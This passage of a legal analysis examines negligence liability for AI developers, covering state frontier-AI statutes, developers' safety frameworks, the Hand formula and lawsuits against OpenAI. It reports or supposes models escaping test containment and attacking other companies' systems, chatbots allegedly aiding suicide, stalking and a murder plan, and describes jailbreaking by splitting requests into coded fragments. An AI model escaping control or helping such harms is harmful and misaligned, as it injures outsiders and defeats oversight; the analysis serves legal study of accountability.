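A standard's weight depends heavily on how precise it is. An electrical standard that specifies the thickness of a wire will settle most disputes about the wire. NIST's framework lists broad aims such as safety, resilience and fairness, and Choi points out that it leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment". If a developer skipped a test, the two sides in a lawsuit could therefore make equally plausible arguments about whether it had followed the framework.

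Choi sees some hope of more precise standards. Commercially successful models use fairly similar methods, and the community that builds them is still small, which may make agreement easier. For now, a plaintiff can use standards mainly to show that a danger was foreseeable. A developer will struggle to argue that a risk was unforeseeable if a well-known document described it years earlier.

### When breaking a statute counts as a breach

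A legislature can replace the general standard with a specific rule. Under negligence per se, breaking a safety statute counts as a breach of duty, and the jury doesn't have to consider separately whether the conduct was reasonable. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man died in a collision while driving a buggy at night without the lights that a statute required. New York's highest court held that jurors were not free to excuse the missing lights.

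States apply the doctrine differently. Illinois courts treat a statutory violation as evidence of negligence that the defendant can answer. California's Evidence Code creates a presumption of carelessness, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done. To use this presumption, the plaintiff must show that the violation caused her injury and that the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm and to protect people like her.

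SB 1047, a 2024 California bill well suited to this doctrine, expressly referred to a developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED. The state's next attempt, SB 53, focuses on transparency, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take the same approach.

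The main duties in all three statutes fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a plan for handling catastrophic risks, called a "frontier AI framework". A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks.

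The table is based on the statutory texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate (2026) bill and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It also uses Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) for Illinois's penalties and its clause on private suits. The signing dates for New York and Illinois come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

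| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
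| Clause on private suits | None | Creates no private right of action | Creates no private right of action |

If a statute has no private right of action, an injured person can't sue under it, but may still be able to sue for negligence and use a violation of the statute to help prove carelessness. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both preserve rights and remedies under other law. Still, defendants in New York and Illinois will argue that legislators who declined to let individuals sue under the statute can't have intended a violation to decide negligence suits in their favor, and some courts may agree. A California plaintiff has a stronger position, because SB 53 has no clause denying a private right of action and reserves only the civil penalty to the attorney general.

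A plaintiff faces a bigger difficulty in showing that the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. Suppose Hugging Face could prove that OpenAI broke its own published framework before the July 2026 attack. Of the three statutes, only SB 53 had a framework duty in effect by then. Hugging Face would say that the legislature wanted to stop models from escaping control and attacking other companies, which is what happened. OpenAI would reply that the legislature was concerned with catastrophes, and that this attack fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI probably has the better argument. According to KQED, the attack did not even trigger SB 53's duty to report an incident.

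SB 53 also lets each company write much of its own rule, unlike a speed limit, which is the same for every driver. Two developers could take identical risks and only the one with the stricter framework would break the statute, so a judge may hesitate to treat the statute as a standard of care. In its findings, the legislature describes the act's purpose as transparency and adds that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", which suggests that courts should go on deciding what due care means. If the only violation is a failure to publish a document, the plaintiff will also struggle to show that it caused her injury.

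Negligence per se is therefore most plausible after a catastrophe, if the developer clearly departed from a specific commitment in its framework. In ordinary cases, the statutes will be more useful as evidence. SB 53's findings call the publication and use of frameworks an industry best practice, and a plaintiff can quote them against a developer that has no framework. From 2028, auditors' reports in Illinois must describe a developer's material deviations from the state's requirements, and the developer must publish a redacted copy.

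Obeying these statutes does not prove that a developer was careful. A driver going 65 miles an hour in thick fog can be careless even if the limit is 70. California's rule on autonomous harm only limits the defenses a developer can raise, so it does not set a standard of care.

English courts ask whether Parliament meant to let individuals sue for breach of a statute, rather than treating the breach as negligence in itself, so a clause like New York's would defeat a claim based on the statute alone. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have tied negligence more closely to legislation by defining the duty of care as a standard of conduct set by national or EU law, but the EU abandoned the proposal in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note.

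### What SB 813 does to liability

California is trying to bring more expertise into these judgments through SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must develop a system for approving "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with proven skill in assessing AI risks. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the bill. Fathom wants experts to keep standards of care up to date so that developers know in advance what to do.

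An early version of the bill would have given certified developers some protection from injury suits. The much more modest signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not make a developer liable solely for failing to meet a standard under the act and does not require anyone to undergo an audit. In a suit over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

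Under SB 813, a developer can show the jury a clean audit, and the plaintiff can reply that the auditor missed the problem or that the developer ignored a warning. The plaintiff's lawyer will probably also ask who paid for the audit, since the statute lets auditors take money from the companies they assess as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Courts would probably have let plaintiffs challenge most audits this way without SB 813, but the statute removes any argument that a clean audit should end the case.

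### Where federal preemption stands

Congress can preempt (override) state law, including negligence law. As of July 2026, it had not done so for AI developers, despite repeated efforts by the Trump administration and its allies.

In 2025 the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws 99 to 1, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favors preemption by Congress. That December, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* describes the administration's effort as stalled in the courts. An executive order can pressure a state but can't repeal its negligence law.

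The administration then asked Congress in March 2026 to preempt state laws on AI developers' liability, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, later drafted a bill with Democratic support. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal plan for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks its sweeping preemption would make the current draft harmful overall.

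Whether a federal law overriding state AI laws would also block negligence claims will depend on its wording. A ban on state "AI laws" might cancel SB 53 but leave ordinary negligence untouched, because negligence law isn't specific to AI. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a woman died after falling from a boat and being hit by its propeller. The federal boat safety statute barred certain state laws and regulations, but the U.S. Supreme Court still let her husband sue the engine's maker under ordinary tort law. But a federal statute that expressly covered developers' liability could end many negligence claims.

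### A developer's own promises

Courts used companies' internal rules as evidence long before AI frameworks existed. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a police car on an emergency call collided with another car, and the trial judge kept the police department's own driving bulletins from the jury. The California Supreme Court held that excluding them was a mistake. An organization's safety rules can help show what reasonable care required, although they don't determine the standard.

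If a developer breaks its own framework, that is often strong evidence against it. Suppose a developer says in its framework that it will test every model's hacking ability before employees use the model, then skips the test to meet a deadline. The developer can hardly claim that the test was pointless or too expensive, because the people who knew most about its models had decided it was worth doing.

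Breaking a safety promise doesn't prove that a developer was negligent, because the developer may have promised more than reasonable care requires. A driver who resolves never to go above 50 on the highway isn't careless just because she does 60. The developer might also have replaced a test it promised with a better one. If every broken promise automatically counted as negligence, developers would have good reason to promise nothing.

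Even treating promises as evidence may reward vagueness. Suppose one developer promises not to put a model on its internal network if the model completes more than 20% of a hacking test, while another promises only "appropriate mitigations". Each then puts a model on its network that scored 30% on the test, and each model causes the same harm. The first developer's lawyers have to explain a broken promise, while the second's can say that the mitigations seemed appropriate at the time. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a client to make the vaguer promise.

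In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's dangers. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also argued that no single company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards.

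Those reasons concern competition and safety, not lawsuits, but the change still matters in court. Under the old policy, someone harmed by a model that Anthropic had developed without adequate safeguards could have accused it of breaking an explicit promise. Now she would have to persuade the jury that a reasonable developer would have paused. She could still use the old pledge as evidence that Anthropic once considered a pause workable. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, Anthropic could not win merely by showing that its rivals would not have paused, but it could ask the jury to consider whether pausing alone would have made anyone safer.

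The new statutes put some limits on how vague a developer's framework can be. California's SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" a list of topics, while New York's statute requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. Both states also require a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A jury can further reduce the advantage of vagueness by asking why an expert company promised so little when its rivals gave numbers.

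### Whether to judge developers like doctors

Custom counts for much more in a medical case. A doctor who follows an accepted practice of her profession has usually taken enough care, even if the jurors think the practice unwise. If doctors disagree among themselves, she can generally follow a practice that a respectable minority of them accept.

Choi argues that this "customary care" standard may suit AI developers better than the ordinary one. Practices are changing quickly, and he doubts that courts could define a single standard of reasonableness for so many kinds of companies and systems. He thinks the customary care standard would still provide some oversight, because experts would have to testify about what the industry actually does, and some practices would be so plainly bad that nobody could defend them as customary.

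In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma proposes licensing the engineers who build commercial AI and having them develop technical standards and police their own profession. This would help create the kind of profession that a standard based on customary care depends on.

AI development currently has no settled professional practice for a court to defer to. Choi himself notes that software developers have long disagreed about what counts as reasonable practice, with little evidence that any one approach is safer. Doctors have licenses to lose and duties to patients that can override their employer's wishes, whereas AI engineers have no comparable license, and executives often make the important decisions about testing and release. The industry's customs may therefore reflect budgets and deadlines as much as expert judgment. American courts have been skeptical of similar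 claims. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal judge in New Jersey refused to recognize a tort of "computer malpractice" merely because computer work was complex.

The choice between the ordinary and professional standards could decide the hospital's case over the missing cutoff. Under the ordinary standard, the hospital can argue that every laboratory should have installed a cutoff, but under the professional standard, the developer could win by proving that none did. The professional standard would help the laboratory without a night watch much less, because one company's habit does not count as a school of thought.

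Even in medicine, courts sometimes refuse to defer to professional custom. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), eye doctors had followed their profession's practice of not routinely testing patients under 40 for glaucoma, and a young woman lost much of her sight. Washington's Supreme Court cited *The T.J. Hooper* and held the doctors negligent because the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

English courts defer more to the accepted practices of experts in any field. Under *Bolam v. Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a person exercising a special skill is not negligent if a responsible body of people with that skill would accept what she did. An English judge might apply this test to AI engineers without any new statute. But since *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), judges can reject an expert practice that has no logical basis.

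American courts have good reason to keep the ordinary standard for now. Jurors can already hear conflicting expert testimony and accept that more than one approach was reasonable. The professional standard would mainly add protection for practices that the whole industry shares, and the companies that benefit from those practices would set them.

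## Testing whether a skipped precaution was a breach

To win, a plaintiff has to name a specific precaution that the developer should have taken and didn't. Saying that the company should have been more careful, or should have tested more, gives jurors nothing to measure. She could instead say that the company should have checked whether its test machines could reach the internet, because a witness can testify about what that check would have cost and what it would have found.

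The usual method has four steps:

1. Name the precise precaution the developer left out.
2. Work out what it would have cost.
3. Estimate how much expected harm it would have prevented, using only what a reasonable developer could have known at the time.
4. Compare the two figures. If the precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, leaving it out was a breach.

Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A 2% chance of a $50 million loss is an expected harm of $1 million, because a company that took this risk 100 times would cause about two such losses, an average of $1 million each time it took the risk.

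### The barge in *Carroll Towing*

Lawyers call this comparison the Hand formula, after Judge Learned Hand, who also wrote the opinion in *The T.J. Hooper*. He set it out in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947).

One evening in January 1944, the man in charge of the barge *Anna C* went ashore in New York, leaving her tied up with a cargo of flour. The next afternoon, two men from a tug adjusted her lines badly while moving other barges nearby. She broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and she sank.

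The companies behind the tug argued that the barge's owner was partly to blame because its man had been away for 21 hours. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was careless if:

B < P × L

Hand applied his formula without numbers. He observed that the harbor was busy with war work and that tugs were constantly moving barges in and out, often in haste. He held that it was therefore fair to expect someone aboard during the working hours of daylight. He left open whether anyone had to be there at night, since the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". The owner recovered in full for the collision, which a man on board could not have prevented, but recovered only two thirds of the damage from the sinking.

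Jurors seldom hear the formula. Under California's standard instruction, they decide what a reasonably careful person would have done. Lawyers use the formula to organize their arguments, and judges can use it to check whether a jury could reasonably find a breach.

Hand's version works as it stands only if the precaution removes the whole risk, and most precautions don't. If the probability of harm is P₀ without the precaution and P₁ with it, the precaution prevents expected harm of (P₀ − P₁) × L. Leaving it out is a breach if:

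B < (P₀ − P₁) × L

Economists call this the marginal form because it concerns the effect of one additional step. A developer that has spent $50 million on safety can still be negligent for omitting another step that costs $100,000, but a developer that has spent almost nothing is not negligent for omitting a step that would have achieved nothing.

Some lawyers dislike deciding negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm. A developer that skips the precaution saves money while strangers bear the risk, and many people think a company should do more for strangers than that comparison requires. Jurors can take that view, because the ordinary jury instruction doesn't require them to decide by comparing costs.

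### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer is about to test how well a model can break into computers. Two weeks of extra containment checks and monitoring would cost $2 million. They would cut the chance that the model escapes and does $50 million of damage to another company from 2% to 0.5%.

(2% − 0.5%) × $50 million = $750,000

The developer would spend $2 million to prevent $750,000 of expected harm, so skipping the checks is not a breach, even if the model later escapes and does the full $50 million of damage.

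Suppose there is also a 1-in-10,000 chance that the escaped model does $100 billion of damage, perhaps by attacking power grids, and that the checks would halve that chance.

(1/10,000 − 1/20,000) × $100 billion = $5 million

The checks now prevent $5.75 million of expected harm for $2 million, so skipping them is a breach.

Suppose the two weeks of work include a one-day, $100,000 check of whether the test machines can reach the internet. This check alone would cut the chance of the ordinary intrusion from 2% to 1%, reducing the expected loss by $500,000. The plaintiff can prove a breach on those figures without any argument about power grids.

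| Precaution left out | Harm considered | Cost | Expected harm prevented | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full two weeks | Intrusion only | $2 million | $750,000 | No |
| Full two weeks | Intrusion and catastrophe | $2 million | $5.75 million | Yes |
| One-day check | Intrusion only | $100,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
| Rest of the two weeks | Intrusion only | $1.9 million | $250,000 | No |

A plaintiff's lawyer should look for the cheapest step that would have prevented the harm. The developer's lawyer will try to describe that step as part of a large, expensive program.

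### Proving the chance of a catastrophe

The case for the full two weeks depends on the rare catastrophe, which accounts for $5 million of the $5.75 million. With the other figures unchanged, the checks are worth their cost only if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 40,000. An expert who estimates that chance at 1 in 1,000 would therefore find the checks easily worth their cost, while one who estimates it at 1 in a million would find them far too expensive.

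Counting past accidents can't settle whether skipping a precaution was a breach. To be 95% confident that something happens less than once in 10,000 tests, a developer would need to run about 30,000 tests without seeing it. No developer is likely to run that many under the same conditions, and a new model would make the old results less useful. Experts have to argue from near misses, the model's measured abilities and the developer's own risk reports.

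It is just as hard to show how much the checks would have helped. If they had removed a tenth of the catastrophic risk instead of half, they would have prevented only $1.75 million of expected harm in total, and skipping them would not be a breach.

The plaintiff has to persuade the jury that, more likely than not, the chance of a catastrophe was high enough to justify the cost of the precaution. She doesn't have to prove that it was exactly 1 in 10,000. Jurors may find it hard to accept that the chance was that high if the catastrophe never happened and she is suing over an ordinary intrusion.

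Hindsight helps a plaintiff argue that an intrusion was likely, because people tend to overestimate an event's probability once they know it happened. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, quotes Judge Frank Easterbrook on a passenger injured when someone pressed an escalator's stop button. The jury could see the injured passenger, "a person, not a probability", but not the people whom an easily reached button had protected.

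If only the ordinary intrusion happened, the developer will also argue that skipping the checks was careless only because of the danger of a catastrophe, so the intrusion is a different kind of harm, like the falling roof tile in the example of the runaway van. The plaintiff will reply that both harms come from the same danger, a model breaking out and attacking other people's computers. She probably has the better argument, because a kind of harm can be foreseeable even if its scale is not.

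### What counts as a cost

The two sides will also argue about the $2 million. Wages and computing time plainly count, but only the amount the precaution adds. If a developer can build a monitoring system once and use it for 50 tests, only a share of its cost should count toward each test.

Delay counts as a burden of the checks only if they would have held up the release. Engineers may be able to run them while colleagues finish other work. A two-week delay postpones sales rather than eliminating them, although the developer may lose some customers for good.

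It is harder to decide how much lost profit to count. Suppose the delay would cost the developer $6 million in profit, $5 million of which would go to rivals as customers switched to their models. If the jury counts the whole $6 million, the checks cost $8 million in total and skipping them is not a breach, even if the jury also counts the risk of catastrophe. If it leaves out the $5 million that goes to rivals, the checks cost $3 million in total and skipping them is a breach.

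Courts should give little weight to profits that move to rivals, because society as a whole loses little when a profit goes to one company instead of another. The developer can point out that Hand wrote of the burden on the barge's owner, and losing $6 million is a real burden. But a delivery company could hardly defend speeding by showing that safe driving would send its customers to a faster competitor.

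Benefits to the public are a stronger justification for skipping a precaution. If a model helps doctors catch infections early, people may die if its release is delayed by two weeks. American courts have long considered the social value of risky conduct. In the English case *Watt v. Hertfordshire County Council* (1954), firefighters hurried to free a woman trapped under a vehicle, carrying a heavy jack they could not properly secure. The jack moved and injured one of them, but the court held that the fire authority had not been negligent. Lord Justice Denning added that a business acting without an emergency would have lost, because making a profit is very different from saving a life.

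The developer can count only the benefit of having the model two weeks sooner, not the benefit of having it at all. It must also subtract what people could already do with existing models. What remains may be small, and it will be hard to prove. One could also object that counting this benefit is unfair, because a hospital whose servers the model wrecks never agreed to take that risk so that others could have a better model sooner.

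The risk of a rival getting ahead is the hardest burden to assess. If the rival is less careful, its lead could make everyone less safe, which is close to the argument Anthropic made when it dropped its pledge to pause. But any developer can say this about its rivals, and if courts routinely accepted it, no developer would have to take precautions that slowed it down. The developer should at least have to show that the two-week delay would have changed who was ahead and that the change would have been dangerous, though few developers could prove either.

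### The GPT-4o testing allegation

Several suits against OpenAI involve disputes about shortened testing. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that OpenAI cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used. They also allege that Sam Altman overrode internal safety objections to speed up the model's release, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes.

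Michael Lines, who has bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt in March 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law's complaint in *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation* alleges that OpenAI planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024 but moved the launch to 13 May, the day before Google was due to present a competing model. It alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into one week to meet that date, whereas GPT-4 had been evaluated for more than six months. The complaint also cites a press report in which someone involved in testing GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the work.

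OpenAI disputes this account. When the *Washington Post* reported on the hurried testing in July 2024, a spokeswoman said the launch had been stressful for staff but the company had not cut corners on safety. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' suit, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It blamed his misuse of ChatGPT and said the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

Even if OpenAI did compress the testing into a week, the plaintiffs would still have to say which tests it should have run. Five more months of checking whether GPT-4o could help someone build a biological weapon would have shown nothing about how it talked to a suicidal teenager. Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, an essay written soon after the Raines sued, says that almost none of the money spent on AI safety had gone to problems like this one. OpenAI could therefore argue that a reasonable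 developer in May 2024 would not have thought to test for it. The plaintiffs could reply that a company building a warm, humanlike chatbot for the public should have tested how it responded to people in distress.

The plaintiffs must also prove that the missing tests would have revealed the fault. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, so a test made up of short exchanges might have missed the fault, however long it lasted.

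The timing of the fault is another problem. Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024, and Tech Justice Law's complaint describes updates to GPT-4o in November 2024 and January 2025. If one of those updates introduced the fault, testing before the May launch could not have found it, and the plaintiffs would have to challenge the testing of that update instead.

Finally, they must show that OpenAI would have acted on the results and that its changes would have prevented the injury. The whole sequence can be unlikely even if each step is likely. If there is a 70% chance that the tests would have revealed the fault, an 80% chance that OpenAI would then have fixed it, and an 80% chance that the fix would have prevented the injury, the chance of all three is about 45%, which falls short of more likely than not.

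The Raines may do better with a different precaution, a rule that ends a conversation after a certain number of self-harm flags. They allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation, according to Tyson & Mendes. OpenAI already had the software, so the rule would have cost little to add. The plaintiffs could also point to the exact messages that would have triggered it, which they can't do for a test that nobody ran. OpenAI could answer that cutting off a distressed person is also risky, and a jury should count that risk as part of the precaution's burden.

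### Gross negligence, recklessness and punitive damages

The standard of care is objective, so an engineer who leaves one connection open during a hacking test may be negligent even though she believes she has closed them all.

Gross negligence, the extreme carelessness that a waiver usually can't excuse, doesn't require awareness of the danger either. A laboratory would probably be grossly negligent if it ran the same test on machines with an ordinary internet connection and nobody watching.

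Unlike negligence, recklessness requires knowledge. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, calls a person reckless if she knows of a risk, or knows facts that make it obvious, and the precaution is such a slight burden compared with the risk that omitting it shows indifference. Apart from the knowledge requirement, this is close to the Hand formula in a case where the burden is far smaller than the risk. For example, a model escapes during a test through a gap that would cost $100,000 to close, and a week later the same engineers repeat the test without closing it.

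Punitive damages usually require even more. Under section 3294 of California's Civil Code, the plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than more likely than not. Malice includes despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have committed, authorized or approved the conduct, so the engineers' recklessness would not be enough. A jury could award punitive damages if a vice-president read the report on the first escape, understood that a second test would probably harm outsiders, and ordered the test anyway to protect a launch date.

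For punitive damages, the harm has to be probable, not merely possible, as Tamura explained in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), the California appeal over the Ford Pinto. An AI executive who knowingly accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $100 billion catastrophe to save $2 million may be negligent under the Hand formula, but he has a good argument against punitive damages because the catastrophe was unlikely. Some scholars would extend punitive damages to such risks, but California law currently does not.

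With a widely used chatbot, by contrast, a fault that is very unlikely to hurt any one user may be almost certain to hurt someone among hundreds of millions. The chance that any one Ford Pinto would burn was also small, but Ford sold a great many, and the court considered the danger to buyers as a group.

Other rules limit punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. California doesn't allow them in a family's own wrongful-death claim, although the dead person's estate can seek them if the person survived the injury even briefly. English courts award them in only a few situations, including wrongdoing calculated to earn the defendant more than it would pay in compensation.

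### What the Pinto memo said

In May 1972 a Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. The jury awarded him about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

The appeals court upheld that result. As the rules required, it described the evidence in the way most favorable to the plaintiffs. By that account, Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank could rupture at about 21 miles an hour, and executives knew this when they approved the car. A shield for the tank would have cost $2.35 a car, and a nylon bladder inside the tank $5.25 to $8. An internal report recommended delaying bladders or similar protection until 1976 to save $10.9 million. Tamura wrote that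 Ford had balanced "human lives and limbs against corporate profits".

The famous Pinto memo is a different document. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) claimed that Ford delayed improvements for eight years because a cost-benefit analysis that put a dollar value on human life showed that making them sooner would not be profitable. The magazine printed the memo's figures in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977). Changing 12.5 million vehicles at $11 each would cost $137 million and prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires. The memo valued these benefits at $49.5 million, counting each death as $200,000. In the popular version, Ford used these figures to decide that paying for the deaths of Pinto drivers would cost less than fixing the Pinto.

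That version is wrong. The memo concerned fires after rollovers, not rear collisions, and Ford prepared it because it expected a new federal safety rule, as Viscusi explains. Its figures covered cars and light trucks in general, not just the roughly two million Pintos on the road. Ford's staff also wrote the memo in 1973, so it can't explain the design of a car that burned in 1972. Viscusi says the memo was nevertheless used against Ford in court. The appeals court's account of Ford's decision relies instead on the crash tests, the testimony of a former Ford executive and the report about saving $10.9 million.

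These corrections don't clear Ford, since the jury had other evidence that executives knew about the danger and delayed cheap improvements to save money. The memo was also seriously flawed, because its figure of $200,000 per death reflected little more than lost income and left out most of what people value about staying alive.

Viscusi prefers the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each receive $910 for taking a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they receive $9.1 million in total for one expected death. The federal Department of Transportation was using that figure when he wrote. In Ford's table, any value above about $690,000 a death would have made the change worth its cost.

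Under the Hand formula, companies are supposed to compare costs with risks, yet juries sometimes punish them for doing so in writing. Viscusi describes a $101 million punitive award against General Motors, which had estimated that preventing fuel fires was worth $2.20 per new car. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler for not using a door latch that would have cost 50 cents more. Appeals courts later overturned both awards, but Viscusi thinks car companies learned from such cases to stop studying safety openly. At General Motors, staff learned to avoid the word "defect". Viscusi proposes giving companies legal protection for their risk analyses.

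A memo showing that executives knew of a danger and chose to save money may be the only proof of conscious disregard, and that protection, if broad, would hide it. A developer that writes nothing down still faces legal risk, because failing to assess an obvious danger can itself be negligent. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their approach to assessing catastrophic risks.

The memo's effect in court depends heavily on what the developer compares in it. Suppose the developer in the invented example writes that the two weeks of checks would cost $2 million, while settlements with victims would probably cost only $300,000. That memo would be disastrous in court because it leaves out any harm the company doesn't expect to pay for. If the developer instead counts all the foreseeable harm to outsiders, considers the rare catastrophe and explains why it ran the $100,000 check, the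 memo could be some of the best evidence for the defense.

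## Judging a case of misuse

A plaintiff who proves that a developer carelessly skipped a precaution may still lose a misuse case, because the developer can argue that the criminal alone is responsible for the harm. Whether this argument works depends mainly on why the developer should have taken the precaution.

### When a crime excuses the developer

Two sections of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* set out the modern American approach. Under section 34, when another person's independent act also contributed to the harm, a defendant is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made its conduct careless. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably gives someone else the chance to do wrong. So if a developer should have guarded against a certain crime and didn't, that crime usually doesn't excuse the developer.

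In the earlier example of the computer worm, the developer should have tested for this kind of misuse because criminals might attempt it, so the crime is not a superseding cause. Suppose instead that a user loses an argument with the model and burns down the library where he was using it. The developer isn't liable for the fire, because testing for worms isn't meant to prevent arson.

Two California cases about stolen vehicles show that the danger of the object matters too. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a woman left her key in her parked car, and a thief drove off and injured someone. The California Supreme Court held that she owed the victim no duty to guard against the thief's bad driving. A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, the same court held that a jury could find the owners of an unlocked bulldozer liable after some young men started it for fun and couldn't stop it. A bulldozer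 is more dangerous in a stranger's hands than a car because far fewer people can operate one safely. A model that could help a novice attack a power grid looks more like the bulldozer than the car.

A 2005 federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over shootings. AI developers will point to the gun makers that have escaped liability, but they have no similar statute to protect them.

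English courts are more reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime. In *Smith v. Littlewoods* (1987), the House of Lords rejected claims against the owner of an empty cinema after vandals set it alight and the fire spread next door. The owner had not known that anyone was lighting fires there. But in *Home Office v. Dorset Yacht* (1970), the same court allowed a claim after young offenders damaged a yacht while escaping from officers who were supposed to be guarding them. A developer that has ignored warnings about a user it could easily block resembles the officers more than the cinema owner.

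### Negligent entrustment

Under the doctrine of negligent entrustment, someone who supplies a dangerous object can be liable for the resulting harm if she knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient was likely to misuse it. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a store sold a rifle to a very drunk man, who shot his former girlfriend with it. Florida's Supreme Court held that she could recover damages from the store.

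Negligent entrustment is the first claim in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint by a woman whose former boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to stalk her. Unlike a store, which can't take back a rifle it has sold, OpenAI can close an account at any moment, so continued access is harder to excuse. But negligent entrustment traditionally covers physical objects, and a court may decide that an online account is not one. Doe has also pleaded ordinary negligence, which doesn't depend on that question.

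Negligent entrustment requires some reason to distrust the particular user, so it helps a plaintiff if the attacker had a flagged account, but not if the attacker seemed like any other customer.

### From a plain request to stolen weights

A developer has the weakest defense when a user plainly asks for help with a crime and gets it. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for murdering her husband and getting away with it. The basic precaution in such a case is to train the model to refuse and to check before release that it does. The user deserves most of the blame, but a company that built its own app on the model and left out the recommended filters may share it.

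Many criminals will ask a series of questions that look harmless one at a time, such as when a campus is busiest, which plenty of students also want to know. The precaution in such cases is a system that considers the whole conversation, and its burden includes refusing novelists and hunters who meant no harm. In its suit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, British Columbia criticizes OpenAI's written guidelines for telling ChatGPT to "assume best intentions", according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. That assumption is a sensible starting point for a single question, but much less so after a user has uploaded photographs of guns and asked about school shootings.

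Other users defeat the safeguards on purpose, which is known as jailbreaking. Someone might split a forbidden request into coded fragments and have the model reassemble them. Developers know that people do this, so the trick is rarely a superseding cause. Breach is harder for the plaintiff to prove, because no developer can block every trick. She can try to show that the developer hadn't tested against similar methods, was slow to fix those it knew about, or didn't watch for repeated attempts. Her case is stronger if the method had been circulating online for six months than if the attacker invented it that morning.

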